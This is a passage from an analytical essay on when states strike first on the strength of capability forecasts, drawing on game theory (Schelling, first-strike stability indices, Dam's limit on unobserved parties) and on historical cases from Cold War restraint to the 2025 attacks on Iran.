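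Critics suggested that Americans are less willing to support a strike on a democracy because the word "democracy" makes them picture a mostly white population. Tomz and Weeks reanalysed the critics' own data. Describing the country as a democracy reduced support for a strike by 0.31 points on the survey's scale when respondents were told nothing about race and by 0.25 points when they were, a difference well within what chance could produce. A larger second survey left slightly more room for doubt. The effect of democracy shrank when the description specified a nonwhite population, though the reduction fell just short of statistical significance.

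Other survey evidence suggests that a nuclear capability alone does not persuade many people that a strike is legitimate. Lawfare reported that few respondents thought either a conventional or a nuclear strike would be legitimate in scenarios about an adversary's strike capability or verbal threats. Whether the threat was nuclear or conventional made little difference.

Opinion about a real country involves much more than the facts in a short description. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran* reports that half of Americans supported strikes on Iran's nuclear programme and only 19% would accept a nuclear Iran. But party loyalty divided people sharply once the United States had acted. Change Research's *Voters Question U.S. Military Action in Iran* found that 85% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats supported the action.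 Supporters most often mentioned the nuclear threat, according to the firm's *Why Voters Support or Oppose Military Action in Iran* (2026). Democrats and Republicans were responding to the same Iranian programme, so the programme alone cannot explain why they disagreed.

Experiments on the public cannot show how a government would judge the same evidence. Survey respondents accept the forecast as a fact, whereas officials have to decide whether to believe it. Officials also have secret intelligence, military advice and responsibility for the result. Public opinion may still influence them. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) gave British members of parliament and American and British officials a scenario in which Iran had attacked their country's bases with chemical weapons. Participants were more willing to support a nuclear response if they read that the public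 strongly favoured one. In a second scenario, about retaliation for a North Korean nuclear attack, public opinion had a clear effect only on the British officials.

Smetana and colleagues studied the use of nuclear weapons after an attack, so their results may not apply to a preventive strike. Their participants were also advising an imaginary leader, with no lives at stake. Actual attacks on nuclear programmes are better evidence of what governments do.

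## How mutual fear and unseen third parties change a first strike

The rule for when to strike, p > K/(sL), treats the chance of hostile use by the rival as fixed. But the rival may attack because it expects to be attacked. Two governments that both prefer peace can go to war because neither trusts the other to wait. Outsiders whom neither government has noticed may then join in, on either side.

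### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small chance of attack can grow because each side fears what the other fears. Schelling (1980) introduced the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

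Suppose that two rivals, A and B, are in a crisis. Each must wait or strike without knowing what the other will do, and the results are as follows:

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 0, B 0 | A −10, B −2 |
| **A strikes** | A −2, B −10 | A −6, B −6 |

Both sides do best if both wait, since the attacker loses 2 even in a successful surprise attack. But a side that is about to be attacked does better to attack as well, because this reduces its loss from 10 to 6.

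Let q be the probability that B will strike. A can expect −10q if it waits and −2(1 − q) − 6q, or −2 − 4q, if it strikes. Striking is better when

−2 − 4q > −10q

which means that q is above one third. A government that wants peace should therefore attack if it thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will. The rival may want peace just as much.

Schelling found that when both sides calculate carefully, a small risk of attack does not set off a spiral in which A's fear gives B reason to fear A, which gives A more to fear. Suppose everyone knows that each side has a 20% chance of attacking by accident or out of sheer irrationality. This is below the one-third threshold for striking first, so A will choose to wait, and B knows that it will. Neither has any reason to fear more than the original 20%. Above the threshold, mutual fear makes war certain. If B's chance of an irrational attack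 is 40%, for example, A will strike, and B will strike because it knows that A will.

The risk can grow gradually when people react out of nervousness instead of calculating, or when governments rely on imperfect warning systems. A radar operator may mistake a bomber for a seagull, or the reverse. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will launch its own forces on weaker evidence, so it will miss fewer real attacks but respond to more false alarms. Its rival is then more likely to be attacked by mistake, which gives it a reason to do the same.

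Suppose that each side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by half a point for every one-point rise in the other's. If a fault adds one point to A's risk, B's rises by half a point, A's rises by another quarter, and so on. In total, A's risk rises by 1.33 points and B's by 0.67. The risks level off because the two response rates multiplied together are less than one. If each side responded to a one-point rise with more than a full point, both risks would keep growing.

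Both sides would be safer if they agreed to be slower to react, but Schelling points out that this agreement is hard to enforce because neither can see how much evidence the other will demand in a crisis. He suggests that the richer side might pay to improve its rival's warning system. Similarly, a business partner might buy a distrustful colleague a padlock so that neither can empty the shared safe alone.

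### Why a peaceful outcome may not last

The strike game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Both sides wait in one and strike in the other. Everyone is better off when both wait, but striking is *risk-dominant*. In a symmetrical game like this one, that means striking is the better choice for a side that thinks its rival is equally likely to wait or strike. At those odds, the average loss is 4 from striking and 5 from waiting. Striking is risk-dominant whenever the threshold for q is below one half.

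In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2010), Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel showed that two sides can keep the peace even when striking is risk-dominant, provided both know exactly how dangerous the situation is. If their assessments differ slightly and each is unsure of the other's, they can keep it only when peace is risk-dominant.

Suppose a government's own assessment is just alarming enough to leave it undecided. It can't tell whether its rival's assessment is more or less alarming, so it thinks the rival is about as likely to strike as to wait. At those odds it strikes. Slightly calmer governments can predict this, which gives them a reason to strike too, and the same reasoning then applies to governments that are calmer still.

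Reciprocal fear is more dangerous than Schelling's calculation suggests, because his two sides knew each other's chance of an irrational attack, while real governments have to estimate it from separate and incomplete intelligence. Chassang and Padró i Miquel found that when fear is the main motive for attack, a promise of outside intervention helps to keep the peace even if the intervention would come late.

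There is some laboratory evidence that people attack out of fear. In *Preemptive Strike* (2013), Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi gave pairs of participants money and let them pay a small amount to destroy a larger amount of their partner's. An attack earned the attacker nothing, but it removed the partner's chance to attack. Participants attacked much more often when their partner could attack them than when their partner could not. Since protection was the only benefit of attacking, fear is the most likely explanation. However, the participants were strangers playing for small sums, so the experiment cannot show how often governments would do the same.

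A side that fears attack does not always have reason to strike first. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that hostility encourages hostility when the losses from conflict are fairly small and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise, a side that expects aggression has a reason to be less aggressive. Suppose that in the strike game each side loses 12 from mutual attack instead of 6, perhaps because it would destroy both countries' cities. A side that expected an attack would lose 10 by waiting and 12 by striking, so it should wait however frightened it is.

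A government in a crisis can often concede instead of waiting or striking. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), Robert Powell analysed crises in which states had this choice and concluded that an advantage in striking first is not enough to make a crisis unstable. Suppose that A can end the crisis by making a concession, and would lose 3 by doing so. A then expects to lose least by waiting if q is below 30%, and by conceding if q is higher. It should therefore never strike, although it would still gain by striking first if its rival were about to attack.

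This holds as long as A loses less than about 3.3 by conceding and the concession ends the danger. If B would use the concession to demand more, A faces the commitment problem again, so whether a state can safely give way depends on what its rival wants.

### What a policy of striking on forecasts does to the rival

Suppose that B is developing a new weapon purely for deterrence and thinks there is a 10% chance that A will attack. B's expected loss is 1 if it waits and 2.4 if it strikes, so it waits. A then announces that it will strike any country that its analysts expect to acquire the weapon. B knows that its own programme is on course, so it raises its estimate of the chance of an attack to 40%. Its expected loss is now 4 if it waits and 3.6 if it strikes, so it should strike.

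B had no plan to attack when A's officials made their forecast. It formed one because of how A had promised to respond, though the officials might afterwards say they had been right to be alarmed by the forecast. A failed strike can also turn a peaceful state hostile, but in this case A's announcement did so without a strike.

The example assumes that B already has forces that could usefully strike A. Many states building their first powerful weapon have no such forces, and attacking would only bring on the war they fear. Such a state may abandon the programme, as Debs and Monteiro predict when programmes are easy to see. It may also hurry to finish the weapon, or hide it.

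Suppose an openly run programme has a 40% chance of being attacked, at a loss of 10. Hiding it means a certain loss of 1 but reduces the chance of attack to 10%. A state that hides its programme therefore expects to lose 2 instead of 4, whether it wants the weapon for conquest or defence.

Widespread hiding then makes it harder to tell dangerous states from frightened ones. Suppose that before A announced its policy, 60% of hostile states and 10% of peaceful ones hid their programmes. Finding a hidden programme had a likelihood ratio of 6 and raised the probability that the state was hostile from 10% to 40%. If 90% of hostile states and 75% of peaceful ones hide their programmes under the new policy, the ratio is only 1.2, and the same finding raises the probability from 10% to about 12%.

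A government that does not intend to attack has good reason to prove it. Schelling took this to be the unusual idea behind President Eisenhower's "open skies" proposal of 1955. The United States wanted to see that the Soviet Union was not preparing an attack, but it also wanted Soviet leaders to see that the United States was not preparing one. A government that reserves the right to strike on a forecast can't offer this reassurance, because its forces might be inactive today and still attack next year if the forecast changes.

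### Forces that can survive an attack

Governments can also reduce mutual fear by changing their weapons. In the strike game, A gains from surprise because a surprise attack destroys forces that B would otherwise use against A. If B puts those forces where A cannot destroy them, A might lose 6 instead of 2 by striking while B waits, the same as if both struck at once. A would then strike only if it thought B was more than 60% likely to strike. Waiting would also become risk-dominant, because if B were equally likely to strike or wait, A would lose 5 on average by waiting and 6 by striking.

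Schelling compares vulnerable forces to the guns in a Western. Either gunfighter can kill the other, so each wants to shoot first. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain much by drawing first, and each would have less reason to fear that the other would. In his view, the stability of the nuclear balance depended on whether each side could still retaliate after an attack, not just on whether each could destroy the other.

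RAND analysts made this idea into a standard for judging nuclear forces. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) define *first-strike stability* as a situation in which each superpower believes the other sees no reason to attack first during a crisis. They consider it more demanding than deterrence. A state may be deterred from starting a war in ordinary times but still strike in a crisis because it thinks war is coming anyway. *Strategic stability* is a broader term for the absence of incentives to start a nuclear war, and some writers also include the absence of incentives to build up arms.

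Kent and Thaler proposed a way to measure first-strike stability in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989). For each side, they compared the cost of a war in which it strikes first, C₁, with the cost of a war in which it strikes second, C₂. Cost here includes the damage a side suffers and an allowance for the damage it fails to inflict. They then multiplied the two sides' ratios:

stability index = (C₁/C₂ for side A) × (C₁/C₂ for side B)

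An index of 1 means that neither side gains by going first, while an index close to 0 means that at least one side gains a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that either side would lose 20 if it struck first and 80 if it struck second. Each ratio is 0.25 and the index is about 0.06. If both sides move their missiles into submarines, each might lose 72 if it struck first and 80 if it struck second. Each ratio is then 0.9 and the index is 0.81.

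If only B moves its missiles, A's ratio rises to 0.9 because A can no longer disarm B. B's ratio stays at 0.25 because A's missiles are still easy to destroy. The index is about 0.23. A would therefore be safer if it protected its own missiles, partly because B would be less tempted to strike them.

The index measures how much the order of attack matters, not how likely a crisis is or how badly either side wants a war. Chrzanowski (1991), in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, warned that such models are useful for only a narrow range of questions. The results depend on assumptions such as how many forces are on alert and how quickly a government would launch its missiles. Chrzanowski thought the detailed results mattered less than the almost self-evident lesson that forces need to be based where they can survive.

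Protecting forces can matter more than reducing their number. Kent and colleagues found that simply cutting American and Soviet weapons would do little for stability and might weaken it. Schelling had illustrated this with a country that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its enemy, where each enemy missile has a 50% chance of destroying the missile it targets. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If the country has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, the enemy needs more than 2,400.

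Two equal arsenals of 800 may therefore be safer than two equal arsenals of 200, because either side would find it harder to build enough extra missiles to disarm the other. Schelling warned against treating such a simple calculation as a strong argument for arms races. A larger arsenal also does more damage if a war starts by accident. But the example shows that a forecast of a rival's missile numbers can be misleading about the danger unless it also covers where the missiles will be and what they can hit.

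Chassang and Padró i Miquel similarly found that larger stocks of weapons can make peace either more or less secure when the two sides assess the situation differently. In the strike game, weapons that increase a surprised side's loss from 10 to 14 lower the threshold for q from one third to one fifth. Weapons that survive a surprise attack and increase the attacker's losses from it raise the threshold.

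Even defensive weapons can make a first strike more attractive. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that stability generally suffers if either superpower deploys nationwide missile defences in competition with the other's offensive forces. A defence that can stop 100 warheads is almost useless against an attack by 1,000, but if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of them on the ground, it may stop the remaining 100.

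Chrzanowski noted a similar danger in relying on a few very capable systems. Better sensors and communications can help a smaller force retaliate effectively, but if the force cannot work without them, an enemy has a reason to attack them first. For the same reason, he expected deep cuts to raise concern about putting too many warheads on too few submarines.

### When there are more than two players

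Schelling observed that two rivals have less reason to make their alert systems slower to react if each also fears an attack from elsewhere. He gave the example of two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building. Each must be ready for a burglar, which makes him a danger to the other. They would still gain by agreeing to be a little slower to shoot. A third party may also cause a war on purpose by carrying out an attack that each rival blames on the other.

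*First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* extended the study of first strikes to all the major nuclear powers and every coalition they might form. This is a large improvement on a two-player model, because a state that disarms one enemy may leave itself exposed to another. However, the analysis still starts from a list of nuclear-armed countries, and a government considering a strike may not know everyone who could respond.

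Some of the most explicit work on this problem concerns civilisations on different planets. According to the "Dark Forest" argument, named after Liu Cixin's 2008 novel, a civilisation that detects another should destroy it at once, because it can't be sure the other is friendly and may find out too late. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines sixteen treatments of when one actor should strike another first, nine about civilisations and seven from the study of human conflict. Ten of the sixteen assume throughout that everyone who can act is already known.

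Otto Kuusela and Debraj Roy's 2024 model closely resembles the problem of acting on a capability forecast. They found that a strong civilisation may attack a weaker one that it expects to overtake it, if it is unsure of the weaker one's intentions. But their model assumes that everyone's location is known, attacks arrive instantly, and a weaker target is completely destroyed, so an attacker need not worry about survivors or witnesses. In 2018, Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis applied a two-player Cold War game to first contact. War was the risk-dominant outcome, though they warned that it might be premature to conclude that humans ought to strike first.

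Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, is more sceptical about attacking. He accepts that the ability to travel between stars can look like a threat in itself. At a tenth of the speed of light, each tonne of a spacecraft carries as much energy as about 0.1 gigatons of TNT, roughly twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. Even a peaceful explorer would therefore have a terrible weapon.

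Korhonen argues that an attacker should still fear retaliation. It must find, hit and destroy its target so completely that the target cannot respond, and be sure that no other civilisation will respond instead. Even an attacker that was 95% sure of each of these four things would have only a 0.95⁴, or about 81%, chance of escaping retaliation, if the four are independent. In a 2024 article, Jebari and Andrea Asker drew a different conclusion from the possibility of unseen civilisations. If humans found one civilisation nearby, they argued, there would probably be many more. Something must then be preventing those civilisations from attacking, so humans would not need to strike first.

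These writers disagree partly because they guess differently about what unseen civilisations would do. Dam instead worked out how likely an unseen party's involvement must be before it might reverse the decision.

### Dam's limit

In Dam's model, an actor has located a rival nearby and wants to survive as long as possible. It can strike the rival, collaborate with it or do neither, and it keeps to its choice through a series of time steps. An unobserved party may also "act", which Dam defines as attacking the actor, helping it or striking the rival.

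Suppose the actor has worked out which of two courses is better if no unobserved party acts, and that it has not observed that either course would itself destroy it. Dam proved that this course remains better under every possible belief about the unobserved parties only if the probability that one of them acts is at most

m/(m + a(n − 1))

Here:

- **m** is the number of extra time steps the actor expects to survive by taking the better course instead of the other one, if no unobserved party acts.
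- **a** is the actor's chance of getting through a step in which nobody attacks it.
- **n** is the number of steps it considers after the first, and must be at least two.

The term a(n − 1) is the most that the other course could gain from an unobserved party. In the worst case, that party attacks the actor as soon as possible if the actor takes the better course, and protects the actor almost perfectly if the actor takes the other one. Let w be the probability that an unobserved party acts. The better course gains m with probability 1 − w and may lose almost a(n − 1) with probability w. It remains the better choice, whatever the actor believes about how that party would act, if (1 − w)m is at least w × a(n − 1), which gives the formula.

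In Dam's main example, nobody attacks the actor in the first step, but the actor *knows* that a rival will attack in every later step. A capability forecast could not establish nearly that much. The actor has a 90% chance of surviving a quiet step, each of its strikes has a 90% chance of destroying the rival, and each attack by the rival has a 99% chance of destroying the actor.

With two later steps, the actor is certain to be present at the first step and has a 0.9 chance of reaching the second, whatever it does. Its chance of reaching the third is about 0.73 if it strikes and 0.008 if it does nothing. The expected number of steps at which it is present is therefore 2.63 if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, and the difference, m, is 0.722. With n at 2, a(n − 1) is 0.9, so the limit is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445.

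If its rival is certain to attack, an actor that thinks there is a 40% chance of outside involvement should strike, whatever it expects the outsiders to do. If it thinks the chance is 50%, whether it should strike depends on what it expects them to do.

The limit is always below one half, because m is always less than a(n − 1). However good a course is when no outsider acts, an unobserved party can in principle do more to reverse the advantage than the course gained in the first place. The limit falls as the actor looks further ahead:

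| Later steps considered | Limit if outsiders may help or harm | Limit if outsiders never help the actor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The figure of 0.039 means that a 4% chance of outside involvement could upset a decision to strike a known aggressor, but only if the helper is remarkably effective. An actor with only a 90% chance of surviving each quiet step will probably not last long, even if it destroys its rival. A helper who made each step almost perfectly safe could keep it alive for nearly all 200 steps. Without such a helper, the actor has much less to gain from doing nothing, so the limit hardly changes with time. The figures in the last column also assume that the actor knows exactly how its rival will behave.

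Delay raises the limit because outsiders who cannot respond for several steps have less time to change the result. Over six later steps, the limit is 0.398 if outsiders can respond at once, 0.525 if their earliest response arrives in the third of those steps, and 0.768 if it arrives in the fifth. In space, the speed of light can delay a response, but Dam's actor cannot rely on this because it can never be certain that it has found everyone nearby.

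### What the limit means for a decision

Dam states that the results recommend no course, and this caveat applies to arguments for restraint as much as to arguments for attack. Even if collaborating with a known partner is better when nobody else acts, an unobserved party might punish collaboration and reward a strike. In Dam's example of a reliable partner, the limit for choosing collaboration over doing nothing is 0.459 across sixty later steps, and it rises to 0.85 if outsiders never help.

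A strike can protect the striker from an outsider. In one of Dam's examples, a strong hidden attacker is about to destroy the actor. Striking the rival reveals the actor to a second, weaker attacker, which attacks before the strong one does and probably fails. The strong attacker now expects to gain less from attacking the actor, which may already be gone, so it uses its only attack elsewhere. On average, the actor is present for 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing. The case is contrived, but it refutes the rule that possible witnesses are always a reason not to attack.

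The limit also covers every belief an actor could hold, including very strange ones. It falls to 0.445 only if the actor believes that the hidden parties will almost certainly destroy the aggressor themselves, protect the actor if it has done nothing, and attack the actor if it has struck. A government would need some reason to expect all this. An alliance might provide part of that reason, if the ally had promised to defend the government against aggression but would abandon it if it attacked first.

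Suppose instead that an unobserved party has a 50% chance of attacking the actor in the first later step, whatever the actor has done, and that such an attack has a 50% chance of success. Over two later steps, the advantage of striking the known aggressor falls from 0.72 steps to about 0.54, but striking is still clearly better. The probability of outside involvement is above Dam's limit, but it doesn't change the decision because the outsider is equally likely to attack whether or not the actor strikes.

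A government deciding whether to strike therefore needs to consider which outsiders would respond differently if it attacked than if it held back. The risk of drawing in the target's ally is a reason not to attack, but in Dam's model outsiders may also punish inaction or remove the need for a strike. If a capability is forecast to spread to many unnamed holders, such outsiders are more likely, but the forecast does not show whom they would help.

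## What happened when states acted on forecasts, or refrained

Wars rarely begin because a state fears an imminent attack. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and classed only three as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

Preventive wars are harder to count because most wars have several motives. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, disputes the common view that preemptive and preventive attacks are rare. It argues that people forget them because they dislike admitting that dictators acted from fear or that democracies planned to start wars. But some of its examples, such as Polish and French thinking about a war against Hitler, never went beyond talk or plans, which suggests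 that governments consider attacking first much more often than they do it.

Attacks on nuclear programmes are easier to identify. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. The best-known attacks of those years involved only four pairs of enemies: the Allies and Germany, Iran and Iraq, Israel and Iraq, and the United States and Iraq. Most of these attacks came during wars that had already started.

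Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, when the two countries had fought before, the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and their foreign policies were far apart. Governments therefore seem to have wanted some evidence of hostility besides the programme. The United States, for example, opposed the French and Israeli bombs but did not plan to bomb either country's reactors. Past fighting predicts which countries a government will fear, but that fear may still be mistaken.

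### Two rivals the United States did not attack

NSC-68, a secret American strategy review from 1950, predicted that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. Later estimates put the true number at about 150, so the forecast was roughly right. There was also plenty of evidence of Soviet hostility. Moscow had imposed communist governments on much of Eastern Europe and backed North Korea's invasion of the South.

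In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to deliberately start a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a real danger to the American mainland. Korhonen explains that the logic behind such proposals was that if there is some chance of war every year, war is certain in the end, and a later war would be more destructive.

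Korhonen calls this argument mathematically sound, but it fails if the yearly chance of war keeps falling fast enough. Suppose the chance is 2% a year for the first decade and halves every decade after that. The chance that war ever comes is then about 33%, and a government that attacks to avoid that risk makes war certain.

In 1953 Eisenhower wondered whether the United States had a duty to attack early. But in August 1954 he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war, and that winter his administration rejected the idea in its formal strategy.

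Historians give different reasons for American restraint. The Office of Net Assessment study lists a strong moral aversion to starting wars as probably the most important. Korhonen emphasises the risk of retaliation, since after 1949 some Soviet bombs would almost certainly have got through, and losing even one city would have been a disaster. This risk cannot explain American restraint between 1945 and 1949, when the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, but Korhonen also doubts that American forces of the time could have reliably won a war against the Soviet Union.

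The diplomat George Kennan gave another reason, based on Soviet intentions. He thought Stalin was hostile but much less reckless than Hitler, and so unlikely to gamble on a world war. There was much stronger evidence that Moscow would exploit weak neighbours than that it would attack the United States. The Soviet Union later built an enormous thermonuclear force and never used it in war.

China was a harder case in some ways, because its troops had fought Americans in Korea and Mao Zedong had talked calmly about surviving a nuclear war. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the American debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In April 1963 General Curtis LeMay, then acting head of the Joint Chiefs, recommended seeking Soviet cooperation to make an attack on China's nuclear facilities less risky. That July the American envoy Averell Harriman raised the Chinese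 programme with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear facilities. He expected a Chinese bomb to have little effect on the balance of power, and he pointed out that Beijing had been cautious about using force. American aircraft might also miss facilities that intelligence had not found. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one a month later.

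American leaders might have held back even if they had thought China was more aggressive, because they expected no great shift in power and had no good plan for a quick victory. Their decision is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that they trusted their reading of Chinese intentions.

The worst fears about a Chinese bomb did not come true. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and by 1972 President Nixon was in Beijing seeking its help against Moscow. But China later helped Pakistan build a bomb, a danger that officials could easily have overlooked if they thought only about whether China would attack.

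### When restraint had worse results

The usual example cited against waiting is March 1936, when Hitler sent a fairly small force into the Rhineland, a border region from which the Treaty of Versailles barred German troops. Scott Silverstone, a historian of preventive war, says in the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019) that French leaders were willing to push the Germans out if Britain at least gave political support, but British leaders refused.

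Silverstone rejects the claim that Britain and France missed an easy chance to prevent the Second World War. British leaders did not yet know what Hitler would do, and they thought an attack would guarantee the great war they were trying to avoid. This explains their choice more than it justifies it, because the war killed tens of millions of people and even a modest chance of preventing it would have been worth a great deal. But nobody knows whether expelling a small force from the Rhineland would have removed Hitler or only delayed him.

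The United States also considered bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994. According to Silverstone, the defense secretary, William Perry, argued strongly for it and President Clinton refused. An agreement that year froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years, but the country tested a bomb in 2006. Those who had predicted a North Korean bomb were right, and diplomacy did not prevent it, but North Korea has not used a nuclear weapon in war in the twenty years since that test.

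### Israel's attacks on two reactors

In 1981 Israeli leaders believed that Osirak, a reactor France was building near Baghdad, would enable Iraq to make nuclear bombs within a few years. Iraqi troops had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, so the leaders had evidence of Iraqi hostility that was independent of the reactor. On 7 June Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician.

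Supporters of the raid say that without it the United States might have faced a nuclear-armed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary during that war, thanked the Israeli commander for making it easier to fight.

Reiter disagreed in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. After the raid, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Reiter cites figures showing the programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000.

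Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, found that the raid forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route but also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. This account seems the most convincing because it explains both why Iraq had no bomb in 1991 and why it had come so near. It leaves open whether Saddam Hussein would have started a weapons programme anyway if the reactor had been left intact.

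Hal Brands and David Palkki used captured recordings to study what Saddam wanted. They reported in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) that he hoped a nuclear bomb would deter Israel from using its own, so that Arab armies could fight a long conventional war to retake territory. Israeli leaders were therefore right to think an Iraqi bomb would be dangerous to them. But the likelier danger was a conventional war fought under its protection, which might have called for different defences than a nuclear attack.

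Israel's second raid, in September 2007, destroyed a reactor that Syria had secretly built at al-Kibar with North Korean help. US intelligence officials had told President George W. Bush that they had high confidence the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant to extract plutonium. Bush declined an Israeli request to bomb the reactor, and Israel, which had fought Syria several times, attacked on its own.

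Silverstone considers Israel's raid on Syria a rare success. In 2,500 years of history, he found only one other preventive attack, Rome's destruction of Carthage, that did not lead to more hostility and violence against the attacker. In the Carnegie Council interview, he said that Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, privately proposed to President Bashar al-Assad a few weeks after the raid that neither side talk about it. Assad was much weaker than Israel and kept quiet.

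Deciding which wars "created" later hostility takes a lot of judgement, so Silverstone's total is less certain than it sounds. But few targets are as convenient as al-Kibar, a single site that Syria had reason never to acknowledge. The raid may also have averted a danger that nobody had forecast. In 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State seized much of eastern Syria, including the area around the site. If the reactor had survived, Islamic State might have taken it and been far harder to deter than Assad.

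### Iraq in 2003

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies estimated that the country had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it. Saddam Hussein had already invaded two neighbours and used chemical weapons against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds.

The agencies were less alarming about whether Saddam would attack the United States. In October 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, sent senators a letter quoting an intelligence official who judged that Saddam was unlikely to start an attack with weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future. The letter added that he would probably become much less restrained if he decided he could no longer deter an American invasion. On this assessment, the planned war was the most likely cause of the attack it was supposed to prevent.

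The Bush administration's strategy document of September 2002 had already argued for acting "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". For several officials, the forecast supported a policy they already favoured. Keller and Mitchell show in *Preemption, Prevention, Prevarication* that people who later joined the administration had named Iraq as a target in policy papers of the 1990s, and that Donald Rumsfeld's first instinct on 11 September 2001 was to hit Saddam as well as Osama bin Laden.

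Keller and Mitchell also criticise the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", which let officials use evidence of a smaller capability to argue for the existence of a much larger one. They could cite possible evidence of chemical weapons to support a claim about "WMD" and then speak of mushroom clouds, though chemical weapons cannot do nuclear damage.

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that the country had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam had concealed his weakness, which helped to mislead the intelligence agencies. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians and about 4,500 American troops. The capability forecast was wrong, and even if it had been right, the agencies' own judgement about whether Iraq would use such weapons gave little support for attacking.

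### Iran before the first attack

Stuxnet, a computer virus that Silverstone attributes to Israel and the United States, destroyed thousands of the centrifuges that Iran's nuclear programme used to enrich uranium. He estimates that it set enrichment back by several years without the political effects of an open attack.

By 2024 Iran was nevertheless much closer to a bomb. USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran’s Nuclear Advances* reproduces American agencies' judgment that, as of September that year, Iran was not building a nuclear weapon but had put itself in a better position to build one if it chose. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, repeated that Iran was not building a weapon and said that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. In June President Trump said she was wrong (Roll Call, 2026).

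The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, reached a similar view. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the agency concluded on 31 May 2025 that three undeclared sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. It found no credible sign that an undeclared programme of this kind was continuing.

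Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. In a statement that day, reported by TPS (2025), Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs. He also said that Iran had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn the uranium into weapons, and could have a weapon within a year or even a few months.

The first claim, about capability, fitted what inspectors had measured, but the second was about a decision and was much harder to check. A few days later the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told CNN that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, as Defense Mirror's *IAEA Chief Admits No Evidence of Iranian Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reported. Israel may have had secret intelligence that the IAEA lacked, but the public evidence supported the claim about uranium far better than the claim about weapons.

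Iran was clearly hostile to Israel. Its leaders had called for Israel's destruction, and it had fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024. But it was still uncertain whether Iran had decided to build a bomb, and whether it would use one against a country that could destroy it in return.

### What the June 2025 attacks achieved

The war lasted twelve days, and Iran reported more than 1,000 dead. The United States joined by bombing the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and Trump said the programme was "obliterated". In an early assessment, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years.

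The attacks also ended most outside monitoring of the programme. Before them, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors have not had access to the bombed sites since. They can no longer verify the state or location of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further, Shafaq News reported. Another 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium is unaccounted for.

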